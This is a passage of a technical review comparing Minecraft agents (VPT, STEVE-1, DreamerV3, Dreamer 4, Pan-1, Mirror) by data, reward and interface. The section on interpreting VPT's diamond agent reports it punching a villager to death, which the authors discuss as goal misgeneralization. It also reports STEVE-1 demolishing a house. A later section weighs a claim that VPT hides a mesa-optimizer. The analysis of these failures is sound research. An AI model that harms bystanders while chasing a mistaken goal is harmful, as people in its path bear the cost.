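The researchers behind UniTeam later studied cave-finding by itself in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024). They used only 100 of the 5,466 cave recordings and counted an attempt as successful if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. Their search method succeeded 43% of the time. Fine-tuning VPT on the same recordings gave 28% for the smallest model, 33% for the middle one and 24% for the largest. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the ten-point gap between search and the best fine-tuned model could easily be chance. The difference in setup time is more certain. Search took 32 minutes, while fine-tuning took between 108 and 212.

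The same researchers also tried GAIL, an imitation method that learns through practice. They gave it VPT's representations of the screen but had it learn its policy from scratch. It never found a cave, even after 22 hours of training, and had trouble with basic actions. The representations alone were evidently not enough here, and the agents that succeeded got their actions from people, either through VPT's cloned policy or by copying the recordings directly.

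### STEVE-1

Captions had barely worked as instructions for VPT. A year later, a team in Toronto (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) did much better in *STEVE-1* by combining VPT with MineCLIP. They used MineCLIP to describe goals to the agent, whereas MineDojo had used it to calculate rewards.

Their method relies on a trick called hindsight relabeling. Suppose a recording shows a player wandering through a forest and then breaking a log. Whatever the player had in mind, the steps before the log broke are an example of how to get to a broken log. The team therefore picked random moments in its recordings, between 15 and 200 steps apart, and used MineCLIP to encode the 16 frames leading up to each one. That encoding, z, became the goal for all the steps since the previous chosen moment. They then fine-tuned VPT to minimize

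Σ_t −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z_1, …, z_t).

This is ordinary behavioral cloning with the goal as an extra input. The recordings need no written descriptions, because a piece of video serves as its own label. The team used about 750 hours of play. Contractors recorded nearly three quarters of it, and various VPT agents generated the rest.

To accept written instructions, the agent also needs to turn a sentence into the kind of encoding a video would produce. The team trained a second, much smaller network to do this, using 2,000 short clips that people had labeled and about 50,000 more pairs of clips and text that MineCLIP had matched automatically. When they removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from this training set, the finished agent could still follow instructions to dig, so most of its understanding of language evidently came from MineCLIP.

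Even after this training, the agent often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. The researchers corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators. During training they hid the goal 10% of the time, so that the network also learned to act without one. During play they computed its output both ways and exaggerated the difference:

output = (1 + λ) · f(o, z) − λ · f(o).

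Here f gives each action's score before the network converts the scores into probabilities, o stands for the frames so far, and λ sets the strength of the effect. For example, suppose the agent is choosing between attacking and walking on. Without a goal the two have equal scores, and with the goal "chop a tree" attacking leads by 1. That lead alone makes the probability of attacking

e^1 / (e^1 + 1) ≈ 73%.

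With λ = 6, the lead becomes 7 × 1 − 6 × 0 = 7, and the probability rises to 99.9%. The agent collected 15 times as much wood with guidance as without it.

Adapting VPT cost about $60, the price of renting eight graphics processors for 12 hours, and added about 1% to the computing already used to pretrain it. The $60 does not cover the cost of VPT itself, MineCLIP or the contractors' wages.

The table shows how many times more STEVE-1 achieved than two earlier agents when it received a suitable instruction.

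| | Compared with unmodified VPT | Compared with VPT steered by captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood collected | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds collected | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance traveled | 4.3 | 2.2 |

"Unmodified VPT" here is the early-game model, which had no goal and little reason to pick up dirt, so the factor of 75 is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with captions is fairer and, if anything, understates the improvement, because the 2022 agent had five minutes per game and STEVE-1 had two and a half. But Lifshitz and colleagues ran only ten games for each instruction. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. "Get dirt" produced about 9 blocks, while a long string of similar phrases ("get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt" and so on) produced about 27.

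The team reports that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of the 13 are simple activities such as swimming or breaking leaves. The other two are building a tower and making planks, which the agent almost never managed when shown only the final goal. When the researchers showed it a clip of gathering the materials and then a clip of the finished task, it built the tower 50% of the time and made the planks 70% of the time. To reach 12, the team must have counted at least one of those two results as robust.

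The agent could not complete longer tasks, such as building a house or getting a diamond. In training, no goal was more than ten seconds away, and performance tended to fall when the researchers allowed more distant ones.

Pretraining was essential to these results. When the team applied the same fine-tuning to a network with random weights, it learned to collect dirt but could not find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a VPT model that had already been trained with RL, even though STEVE-1's own training used no reward. Training for one goal had apparently given the network skills that were useful for other goals.

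STEVE-1 therefore fits poorly with the continuity reading. AlphaGo's imitation network was a good starting point for winning at Go, the game it had learned from, whereas VPT could be cheaply adapted to many goals that nobody had specified during its training. But those goals were all short tasks that players in the videos often do.

### Inside the diamond agent

Other researchers used the released weights to study how VPT chooses its actions. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined a version trained with RL to make diamond pickaxes. The agent can look back over only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but a successful attempt at the pickaxe takes three to ten minutes. The researchers were puzzled that it could still look for wood or iron at the right stage.

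The network has 64 attention heads, components that control how much each remembered frame contributes to the current output. The researchers plotted the strongest attention to each frame and found that the agent always drew on the last three or four frames and often on a few earlier "key frames". One key frame showed a dirt block that the agent had just broken, and another showed the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that the agent uses such frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative.

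A more direct experiment removed the agent's memory, leaving it only the current frame. The agent barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything, so it clearly needs its memory. But the experiment removed the recent frames and the key frames together, so it can't confirm that the key frames have the role the researchers propose. Removing only the key frames would be a better test.

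Single episodes were poor evidence about the agent's behavior. In one trial, the researchers gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start of the game. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop a tree. The researchers had not recorded this, and they ran more than 500 further episodes before it happened again. In most of those episodes, the agent used the logs sensibly. In another trial, they gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The ore gave about 20 times as much reward as the tree, but the agent went for the tree the first time and the ore the second.

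### The villager under the leaves

The study's best-known experiment tested a guess that the agent recognized trees partly by their surroundings. Minecraft's villagers are computer-controlled characters, some of whom wear brown. The researchers first looked for villagers already standing under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked them, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then built a tree with a villager in place of the trunk, and held the villager still with four invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

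Jucys and colleagues call the agent's attacks on the villager goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Much of their evidence suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. When the agent was far from a tree, its output depended more on the leaves than on the trunk. One layer of its vision network did not clearly separate the villager from the tree around it. After one attack, the agent opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping wood, although it had collected nothing. In another episode, it punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above.

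All this fits an agent that was still trying to get wood and failed to see what it was hitting. Nothing had taught it to leave villagers alone either, since it was rewarded only for items. A clearer case of a wrong goal would be an agent that can tell villagers from trees and attacks villagers anyway. The experiment shows that an agent can look competent in ordinary games while relying on a cue, such as leaves overhead, that fails badly in an unusual scene, but not that the network contains a goal separate from its habits of seeing and acting.

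The mistake could have come from either the videos or the reward training, because the researchers studied a single set of weights and did not repeat the test on the policy before RL. They did find that STEVE-1, when told to chop trees in a village, spent several minutes demolishing a house. Lifshitz and colleagues had noticed similar errors, such as hitting the nearest animal after seeing a clip of someone hitting a cow.

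One possible remedy is to let the agent attack only when its confidence in that action passes a high threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the agent left the villager alone and stopped swinging at the air. It also chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass because the threshold blocked an action it needed for the task.

### Retraining VPT for survival and an iron sword

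In a small project, students tried to give VPT new goals through RL. In one experiment, they rewarded the diamond agent for exploring and penalized it for taking damage or dying. They report that it became better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters, though they did not evaluate it thoroughly. Their other two experiments largely failed.

In the first of these, they tried to teach the early-game model to make an iron sword in five phases, each with rewards for some of the necessary materials. The agent made no meaningful progress. They varied the learning rate and the KL penalty over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept to its old behavior or deteriorated into random wandering. In the second, they rewarded the diamond agent for collecting items, hoping it would learn to stay alive to collect more. It gathered plenty of items but did not learn to eat or build a shelter,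 and kept dying of hunger or in attacks at night.

The students suggested that VPT contains a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its designers are training it for. They proposed that VPT had acquired the objective of imitating human players and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards.

A much simpler explanation is that they trained it very little. Each phase lasted 10,000 game ticks in ten copies of the game. If every copy ran for the full 10,000 ticks, all five phases together come to

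5 × 10 × 10,000 / (20 × 3,600) ≈ 7 hours

of play. The VPT team's agent practiced for about 233,000 hours. A cloned policy produces likely human actions because its weights encode them, and it will go on doing so until training has changed the weights enough. Its persistence after seven hours is no sign that it is searching for anything.

The sword agent's two failures also have ordinary causes. Baker and colleagues had found that too strong a KL penalty limits what the policy can learn, while a penalty that is too weak lets RL erase the skills it already has. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes the same kind of forgetting in two other games, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and in simulated robot tasks, so the problem isn't specific to VPT.

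The students' rewards may have made matters worse. They penalized the sword agent 0.1 points per tick and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points in 25 seconds of unsuccessful play as it did by dying. The failure to survive may stem from the diamond agent's training, which used ten-minute episodes in new worlds. A new Minecraft world normally begins in the morning and has about ten minutes of daylight, so the agent would almost never have encountered night during its RL training. The students noted that this model had no survival strategies to build on.

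*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) also provides direct evidence that VPT can learn from new rewards. Its agents began as the house-building version of VPT and learned through RL to collect particular items, including cobblestone and sand. The researchers trained each agent in worlds where its item was close by, which made early success likely. They left most of VPT's weights unchanged, trained only small added modules and the value function, and used a KL penalty that faded over time. They found the penalty important even though so few weights were changing. If the pretrained policy pursued its own objective against any new reward, it should have resisted this training too.

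## Later Minecraft agents trained without one of the ingredients

VPT needed human video, recorded actions, a hand-written reward and a great deal of practice in the live game. Baker and colleagues tested removing the pretraining, but every agent in that comparison had the same reward and practiced in the live game. Between 2023 and 2026, four other Minecraft agents were each trained without one or more of these ingredients. DreamerV3 used no human data, Dreamer 4 did not practice in the live game, Pan-1 had no hand-written reward, and Mirror, in its main setting, had neither a reward nor recorded human actions.

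These agents are less controlled tests than an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. Each team also used a different network and learning method, and one made the controls much easier.

### DreamerV3: no human data

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learned to collect diamonds without seeing anybody play. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent then practices mostly on the model's predictions.

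The world model keeps a running summary of the game so far, h_t, and a compact code for the current observation, z_t. It updates the summary with

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where a_{t−1} is the previous action. During real play, an encoder calculates z_t from what the agent observes. Another part of the network learns to guess z_t from h_t alone, before the observation arrives. Once these guesses are good enough, the algorithm can use them in place of real observations and continue a game that never took place. The model also predicts the reward at each step and whether the episode ends.

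The policy trains entirely on these imagined continuations, which last only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, with a value function standing in for any later rewards. The algorithm also keeps its real experience and trains on each step about 32 times on average, whereas VPT's PPG used most of its experience only a few times. DreamerV3 therefore needed much less live play. Its 100 million steps come to

100,000,000 / (20 × 3,600) ≈ 1,400 hours,

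compared with about 233,000 hours for VPT. (The paper equates the 100 million steps to about 100 days of play, but at 20 steps a second they take 58.)

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starts, and all ten found at least one diamond. But by the end of training, the agents found a diamond in just 0.4% of episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes. Each agent trained for about nine days on a single A100 processor. The team did not tune the algorithm for Minecraft and used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks.

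The controls were much easier than VPT's. The agent picked one action at a time from a short list and crafted an item with a single command, so it never had to drag anything with a cursor. When it jumped, the environment held the key down for the necessary 200 milliseconds. It also received its health, its hunger, the item in its hand and exact counts of everything it was carrying, whereas VPT's agent saw only the screen.

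The team changed how blocks break as well. They followed an earlier project's setting because a policy that picks actions at random has trouble keeping a key pressed. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, describe this setting as accelerated mining. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a log broke after three attacks instead of 60. A policy that attacks half the time would then have a

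(1/2)^3 = 12.5%

chance of breaking it at the first attempt, compared with about 9 in 10^19 at normal speed.

DreamerV3 got one point for its first log, plank, stick and so on through 12 items, ending with the diamond. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and got them back when it healed. VPT had more help in one respect, because it was rewarded for each of the three iron ingots a pickaxe needs. DreamerV3 got a point only for its first ingot and had to learn that it needed more. For both agents, people had worked out the route to diamonds and rewarded the steps along it.

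#### Was "impossible" wrong?

Baker and colleagues had said their method handles tasks that are impossible to learn from scratch with RL. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, so the claim is false if it meant that no agent could do this. But Hafner and colleagues did not attempt the task with a mouse and keyboard at normal mining speed, so their result doesn't refute the claim if it was only about that version.

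The other algorithms in their experiment show how much the easier setting mattered. Ryu and colleagues took success rates from the published learning curves at 10 million steps, or about 140 hours of play. By then PPO was collecting logs in 75% of episodes and making stone pickaxes in 6%. VPT's agent with random weights, trained with PPG, never learned to collect logs reliably. PPO doesn't use DreamerV3's world model, so most of that difference must come from the controls, the mining speed and the extra information.

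The world model was important later in the chain. At the same point in training, DreamerV3 made stone pickaxes in 40% of episodes. After 100 million steps it averaged 9.1 points, while the best of the three other algorithms averaged 7.1. None of those three found a diamond.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, says that Dreamer is "to our knowledge" the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or curricula. The winner of the 2021 MineRL introductory track had found diamonds about 50 times as often as DreamerV3 without a human dataset, but it used hand-designed actions and 25 times as many frames of practice. DreamerV3's advance was that it needed much less engineering and practice.

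This partly supports the displacement reading, because better RL made human data unnecessary for an easier form of the task, as AlphaGo Zero had done for Go. But DreamerV3 still depended heavily on prediction. In an experiment on 14 other tasks, the 2023 team stopped either the reward or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the world model's internal representations, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. The agent's data came from its own play rather than from people, but it learned much of what it knew by predicting that data. The researchers noted that this reliance on reconstruction might allow later versions to pretrain on video, and the next Dreamer did so.

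### Dreamer 4: no live play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that did not play Minecraft until its final test. It was trained this way because, although dying in Minecraft does no harm, a half-trained robot can break things. Dreamer 4 used no web video and learned only from 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI's contractors had made for VPT. These recordings include the players' actions and a log of events such as crafting an item.

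The team first trained a world model with 2 billion parameters to predict each frame from earlier frames and actions. The model produces each frame by turning random noise into a picture in four passes. This is fast enough to generate 21 frames a second on one H100 processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

The researchers then used the event log to mark clips in which players completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. They extended the network to predict the player's next actions for a given task and whether the player would complete it. They used the action predictions as a cloned policy and the success predictions as a reward model.

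Finally, they improved the policy with RL. Each imagined game began at a moment from the recordings. The policy chose actions, the world model produced the frames that would follow, and the reward model scored them. The policy's weights θ changed so as to reduce

L(θ) = (1 − α) · mean_{D⁻}[ln π_θ(a | s)] − α · mean_{D⁺}[ln π_θ(a | s)] + β · mean[KL(π_θ, π_prior)].

D⁺ contains the imagined moments after which the agent did at least as well as the value function predicted, and D⁻ contains the others. Training makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely, regardless of how far the result was from the prediction, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate. The team set α to 0.5, which gives good and bad outcomes equal weight, and β to 0.3.

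The last term is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned one, π_prior. VPT had a similar penalty, but Dreamer 4 reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence. If the cloned policy takes some action 0.1% of the time and RL raises this to 50%, the divergence is about 0.69 in VPT's version and 2.76 in Dreamer 4's. VPT's penalty mainly keeps the policy from losing behaviors it already had, while Dreamer 4's mainly discourages actions that people almost never take. Hafner and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within reasonable behavior, which is particularly useful offline because the world model was trained on few examples of what happens after an action that people avoid.

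#### What each stage added

The team tested its agents in 1,000 hour-long episodes, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as VPT. It gave Dreamer 4 one task at a time from a fixed list of 25 prompts: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, and so on. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
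|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game model, before RL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from random weights, no task prompts | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from random weights | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, then imagined RL (Dreamer 4) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Learning first to predict video made a large difference. A network that started as a world model made iron pickaxes in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for one that started from random weights. It also did better than a network that started as Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from far more text and images but hadn't specialized in Minecraft. However, the world model trained on all the recordings, which gave it an advantage over the other cloning agents, which trained only on the clips relevant to the tasks.

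RL in imagination improved success rates only slightly for early items, which the cloned policy already obtained in most episodes, and more for later ones. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to 13. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 7 of its 1,000 episodes, and the cloned policy found none. If the two were equally good at finding diamonds, the chance that all seven successes came from Dreamer 4 would be (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. So RL probably helped, although the exact diamond rate is uncertain.

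The prompts mattered as much as any training stage. Without them, the success rate for stone pickaxes fell from 53.8% to 8.8% for the policy cloned from random weights, and from 89.4% to 38.4% for the one cloned from the world model. A cloned policy can evidently have a skill but seldom use it because nothing prompts it at the right moment, which may help explain why VPT's pretrained policy never made a tool.

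The first two rows cast some doubt on VPT's main hypothesis, that contractor recordings are more useful for labeling web video than for training a policy directly. Neither agent received prompts, yet the one cloned directly from the recordings did much better. But that agent also trained on clips chosen for the task, saw images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 128 × 128, and used a newer kind of network. The result shows that a few thousand hours of relevant, accurately labeled play can be more useful than a much larger collection of ordinary video, but it doesn't show that the VPT team was wrong about its own networks.

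Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all 270,000 hours of VPT's video before filtering. VPT's policy trained on 70,000 hours, which makes the ratio closer to 28. They also compare Dreamer 4 with VPT before RL. After RL in the live game, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, far more often than Dreamer 4 did in an hour.

#### Two experiments missing from VPT

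Dreamer 4 comes close to supplying the two comparisons that the VPT team didn't make. The first is an agent that learns the route to diamonds purely by imitation. The policy cloned from Dreamer 4's world model learned this way and got no further than the iron pickaxe. The second is an agent that starts RL from a policy cloned only on contractors' play. Dreamer 4 did this and reached diamonds, so imitation followed by RL can get that far without internet video. This favors the continuity reading, although the absorption reading also predicts the improvement from RL.

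The low diamond rate may come from the smaller dataset, the lack of live play, or errors in the world model. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft world model the team tested. But the model retains only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and the contents of the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Because of that short memory, an agent can't practice a long search for diamonds inside the model, though the value function carries some information about rewards further ahead.

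The team also tested how many recorded actions a world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only part of them. They then measured how closely its predictions matched real frames on two standard scales. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85% of the possible improvement on one scale and all of it on the other. With 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%. In another test, the model received actions only for the ordinary Minecraft world. Its training data for the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery and blocks, was video without actions, yet it achieved 76% and 80% on the two scales there.

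VPT's inverse dynamics model had also needed only about 100 hours of labeled play. A network seems able to learn what the keys do from a small amount of labeled data and the rest about the game from unlabeled video. However, Hafner and colleagues evaluated only the frames predicted by the world model that had 100 hours of actions, and did not train an agent inside it.

### Pan-1: no hand-written reward

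DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both relied on people to list the items worth getting. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), from the robotics company Pantograph, describes Pan-1, a network with 4 billion parameters. Pan-1 instead receives an image of the desired result, such as a village wall with its gap filled in, and tries to produce that result.

The training goals came from hindsight relabeling, as in STEVE-1, with a single later frame of the video used as the goal for the frames before it. An hour of video at 20 frames a second provides about 2.6 billion pairs of an earlier frame and a later goal frame, although many are nearly identical.

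From these pairs, a network can learn a value function without knowing any actions. For a present situation o and a goal picture g, the value is roughly

V(o, g) ≈ P(the player later reaches g | o).

A player facing the gap in the wall with blocks in hand is more likely to fill it than one lost in a cave, so the first situation has a higher value. The network can also learn which frame is likely to come next when a player is heading for a particular goal.

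An agent still has to know which keys to press. In principle, with a good value function it can pick the action that promises the best next situation:

a_t = argmax_a E[V(o_{t+1}, g) | o_t, a].

It then has to look only one step ahead, since the value function already accounts for the later steps. Pantograph could therefore leave actions out of pretraining and add a smaller set of recordings with actions afterward. In an online discussion of the model, Alex, one of the company's founders, said the pretraining used about 500,000 hours of video, which is roughly seven times as much as VPT's policy used. Ryu and colleagues reported 2,000 hours of action data.

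Pan-1 can fight monsters, explore to find particular objects, cross obstacle courses and build simple structures. Its test goals included adding a wooden floor to a house, extending a stone wall, and harvesting and replanting a crop. Pantograph chose these goals after training, so the model had not practiced them specifically. Dreamer 4 could respond only to its 20 tasks, and both versions of Dreamer needed someone to define success before training.

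STEVE-1 learned goals in a short fine-tuning stage, from clips of at most ten seconds. Pantograph argues that teaching goals only after pretraining limits how well they generalize, and gives this as the reason Pan-1 learned them from the start. That may be right, but Pan-1 also trained on far more video than the VPT model STEVE-1 was built on, so its wider range of behavior could come partly from the extra video.

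A value function learned from video has a weakness that a reward function doesn't, because it measures how often players go on to reach a goal rather than how well an agent could reach it. If most people who approach a lava lake turn back, the function will assign a low value to reaching the far shore even if a careful player could cross. Pantograph's response is that a large enough model can infer a player's skill and habits from the video and adjust its estimates to match.

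Alex described Pan-1 as "a lot less consistent" than the conventional programs that control game characters, but capable of more varied behavior. It also didn't understand language, so users had to supply a picture of the result they wanted. They could easily request a wall this way, but an instruction such as "don't hurt the villagers" is hard to show in a picture.

Pantograph calls its method RL on video. RL usually includes trial and error, but Pan-1 learns its values from recordings of other players. In that sense the method belongs mostly to the pretraining route, even though the values it learns to predict are a standard part of RL. Its results are evidence that pretraining can supply goals as well as habits. They are less informative about long sequences of steps, because Pantograph's goals are scenes to bring about rather than items at the end of a crafting chain.

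### Mirror: no reward or human action labels

VPT used its inverse dynamics model to label old videos. Ryu and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used one to control the agent. Their system, Mirror, has a video planner that generates the next moments of the game as a skilled player might play them. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) then works out which keys and mouse movements would make those pictures come true. In symbols,

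ô_{t+1} ~ p_plan(o | o_1, …, o_t, task), then a_t ~ p_IDM(a | o_1, …, o_t, ô_{t+1}),

where ô_{t+1} is the frame the planner proposes. In practice, the planner produces 1.6 seconds of video at a time and makes a new plan from whatever happens next.

In the main setting, the IDM begins without knowing what any key does. It guesses an action, the agent carries it out, and training then raises

log p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, o_{t+1}),

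where o_{t+1} is the frame that actually followed. Every attempt is therefore a correct example, even when the plan fails. If the planner shows the inventory opening and the IDM presses the jump key, the IDM still learns what jumping looks like.

Torabi and colleagues tried a similar loop in 2018, and Baker and colleagues expected it to stall in Minecraft. Mirror avoids stalling by using the planner and some random noise in the actions. When the agent reaches a step it can't yet do, the planner keeps proposing the same next frames, and the agent keeps trying until the noise produces the right action. The IDM learns from this success, and the agent can soon get past the step regularly.

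A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a task has five new steps, and at each one a random action is right 1 time in 100. An agent that acts at random completes all five in a row once in

100^5 = 10 billion

attempts. An agent that can wait at each step until it succeeds needs about 5 × 100 = 500 tries. The team also made the noise change slowly, so that a randomly pressed button tends to stay down for a while. This helps with actions like chopping a tree.

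#### How far the agent got

Ryu and colleagues ran this process for about 140 hours of play, in the full mouse-and-keyboard interface. Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of 128 one-hour test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, but it found no diamonds.

After the same amount of play, DreamerV3 had made iron pickaxes in 1.7% of episodes, despite having a reward and easier controls. But its episodes were shorter and ended when the agent died. Under those stricter rules, Mirror's rate falls to 8.6% (11 of 128 episodes), which is still well ahead. DreamerV3 had completed only a tenth of its full training at that point, however, and it did find diamonds by the end. It had also seen no human play, while Mirror's planner had seen a great deal.

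To test whether the planner was limiting the agent, the team replaced the planner with an "oracle", a copy of the game in which one of VPT's RL agents played on from the current moment. Mirror's IDM received the resulting pictures but not the key presses. With this guide, the agent obtained its first diamonds after about 80 hours. The IDM can therefore learn all the necessary controls from its own attempts, and the agent had been limited by the planner's knowledge of what to do. Because the oracle had learned from a reward, this experiment doesn't show that an agent can reach diamonds by self-practice without a reward anywhere in its training.

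Mirror also did well on two of the BASALT tasks. For each task, the researchers adapted the planner to videos of people doing it, then gave the IDM five hours of practice. They counted successes in the contest's 11 test worlds using fixed criteria instead of human judges. The table gives success rates in percent.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, no human action labels | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
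| Mirror, with human action labels | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| VPT, fine-tuned by cloning | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| Human players | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Mirror's lead over UniTeam in finding caves could be luck, because with so few worlds its 82% means nine successes and UniTeam's 64% means seven. Its waterfalls are more impressive, because the only other agent to make any was GoUp, which used a script for them. Mirror had to place the water, walk away and end the episode looking back at it, and only the videos had shown it that order. It failed completely at the two building tasks.

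#### Where human knowledge came in

Mirror trained without reward, and its IDM trained without human key presses, but the system still relied heavily on human play. Its planner began as Cosmos3-Nano, a general video model from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters, and then trained on about 2,900 hours of the VPT contractors' video. The planner had therefore learned how expert play should look from moment to moment before the agent began practicing in the game. Practice taught the agent how to produce those scenes. In VPT, practice also changed what the agent tried to do.

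The contractors' logs also helped indirectly. The original videos don't show the mouse cursor inside menus, so the team drew it in from the recorded positions. For the diamond task, they used logged events to cut the footage into 16 subgoals, from the first wood log to the diamond. During play, a hand-written program checked the agent's inventory, worked backward from a diamond to find the next missing item, and set that item as the planner's goal. The planner could not handle an hour-long task without this program. Mirror has no reward function, but people still supplied the order of the steps, much as they had for VPT and Dreamer.

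The researchers also ended a training episode if the agent took too long to reach a milestone, and sometimes restarted the agent from a saved game in which it already had a stone pickaxe. They acknowledge that such rules could favor successful play, but argue that the effect was small, because at least 92% of the milestones the agent reached came within the time limits.

The IDM needed practice to learn some skills. In a separate test, the team gave the planner short written instructions and compared IDMs. An IDM that had learned only from random movement never chopped down a tree, while one that had practiced with the planner did so in all ten attempts. Across all ten instructions, the IDM that had practiced succeeded 64% of the time, close to the 71% for an IDM trained on human actions.

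Most of Mirror's remaining problems are in the planner. An unskilled agent gets into situations that human players rarely face, so the planner has few examples of how to get out of them. The training clips included 153 hours of mining cobblestone but only 9.5 hours of mining diamonds, and between 2.7 and 12.3 hours for each crafting, placing or smelting step. Some actions also have no visible effect on the screen, so the IDM can't learn them from pictures alone. Ryu and colleagues expect a small amount of recorded action data to solve this.

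#### Diamonds without a reward

In another version of the experiment, the team trained the IDM on about 3,000 hours of recorded human actions and gave it no practice in the game. This agent found diamonds in 7 of its 128 episodes (5.5%), against 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) for Dreamer 4. Those counts are small, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Ryu and colleagues take this as evidence for splitting the problem between a video planner and an IDM. A policy like Dreamer 4's has to learn what to do from recordings that include actions, while a video planner can learn it from any video, and the IDM then has only the simpler task of finding the right keys. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because the agents differed in other ways. Mirror's planner was seven times the size of Dreamer 4's whole network and was trained on general video before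 Minecraft. The two agents also used different programs to choose the next subgoal.

This version of Mirror had no RL, which is the more important fact for the three readings. It reached a diamond with a mouse and keyboard by predicting what a human player's screen would show next and which actions would produce it. Of the four agents, it provides the best evidence for the displacement reading. But prediction has not yet replaced RL for reaching diamonds quickly and often. VPT found them more than three times as often in a sixth of the time, and it went on to make diamond pickaxes.

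### The five agents side by side

The success rates below come from episodes of different lengths: ten minutes for VPT, up to 30 for DreamerV3, and an hour for Dreamer 4 and Mirror. The interface matters at least as much. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that language-model agents finished the entire game in October 2026, but they played by writing programs for a library of ready-made bot commands. DreamerV3 is the only agent in the table that learned without human recordings, and also the only one with simplified crafting and mining. None of the agents in the table has yet reached a diamond without human recordings while using a mouse and keyboard at normal speed.

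| Agent | Human video | Human action labels | Reward | Live play in training | Interface | Best item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL | About 70,000 hours from the web | About 2,000 hours, mainly to train the IDM | Hand-written, for items | About 233,000 hours | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe (2.5% of episodes) |
| DreamerV3 | None | None | Hand-written, for 12 items | About 1,400 hours | One-step crafting, faster mining, inventory counts | Diamond (0.4%) |
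| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours from contractors | 2,541 hours | Learned from logged successes at 20 chosen tasks | None | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond (0.7%) |
| Pan-1 | About 500,000 hours | About 2,000 hours | None; later frames serve as goals | None in the basic recipe | Goals given as pictures | Goals are scenes, not items |
| Mirror, self-practice | About 2,900 hours from contractors, plus general video | None for the IDM; logs helped prepare the planner's video | None; a program picks subgoals | About 140 hours | Mouse and keyboard | Iron pickaxe (15.6%) |
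| Mirror, offline | Same as above | About 3,000 hours | None; a program picks subgoals | None | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond (5.5%) |

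## Which parts of the method spread beyond Minecraft players trained on video

Baker and colleagues expected their method, VPT, to work outside Minecraft. They wrote that it "could be applied to any domain", and their main example was ordinary computer use, such as navigating websites or booking flights. In its announcement, OpenAI called the agent a step toward general computer-using agents and said the results "bode well for other similar domains".

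It helps to check this forecast separately for two parts of the method, the order of training (pretraining, then RL) and the source of the data (internet video with inferred actions). Most developers adopted one without the other.

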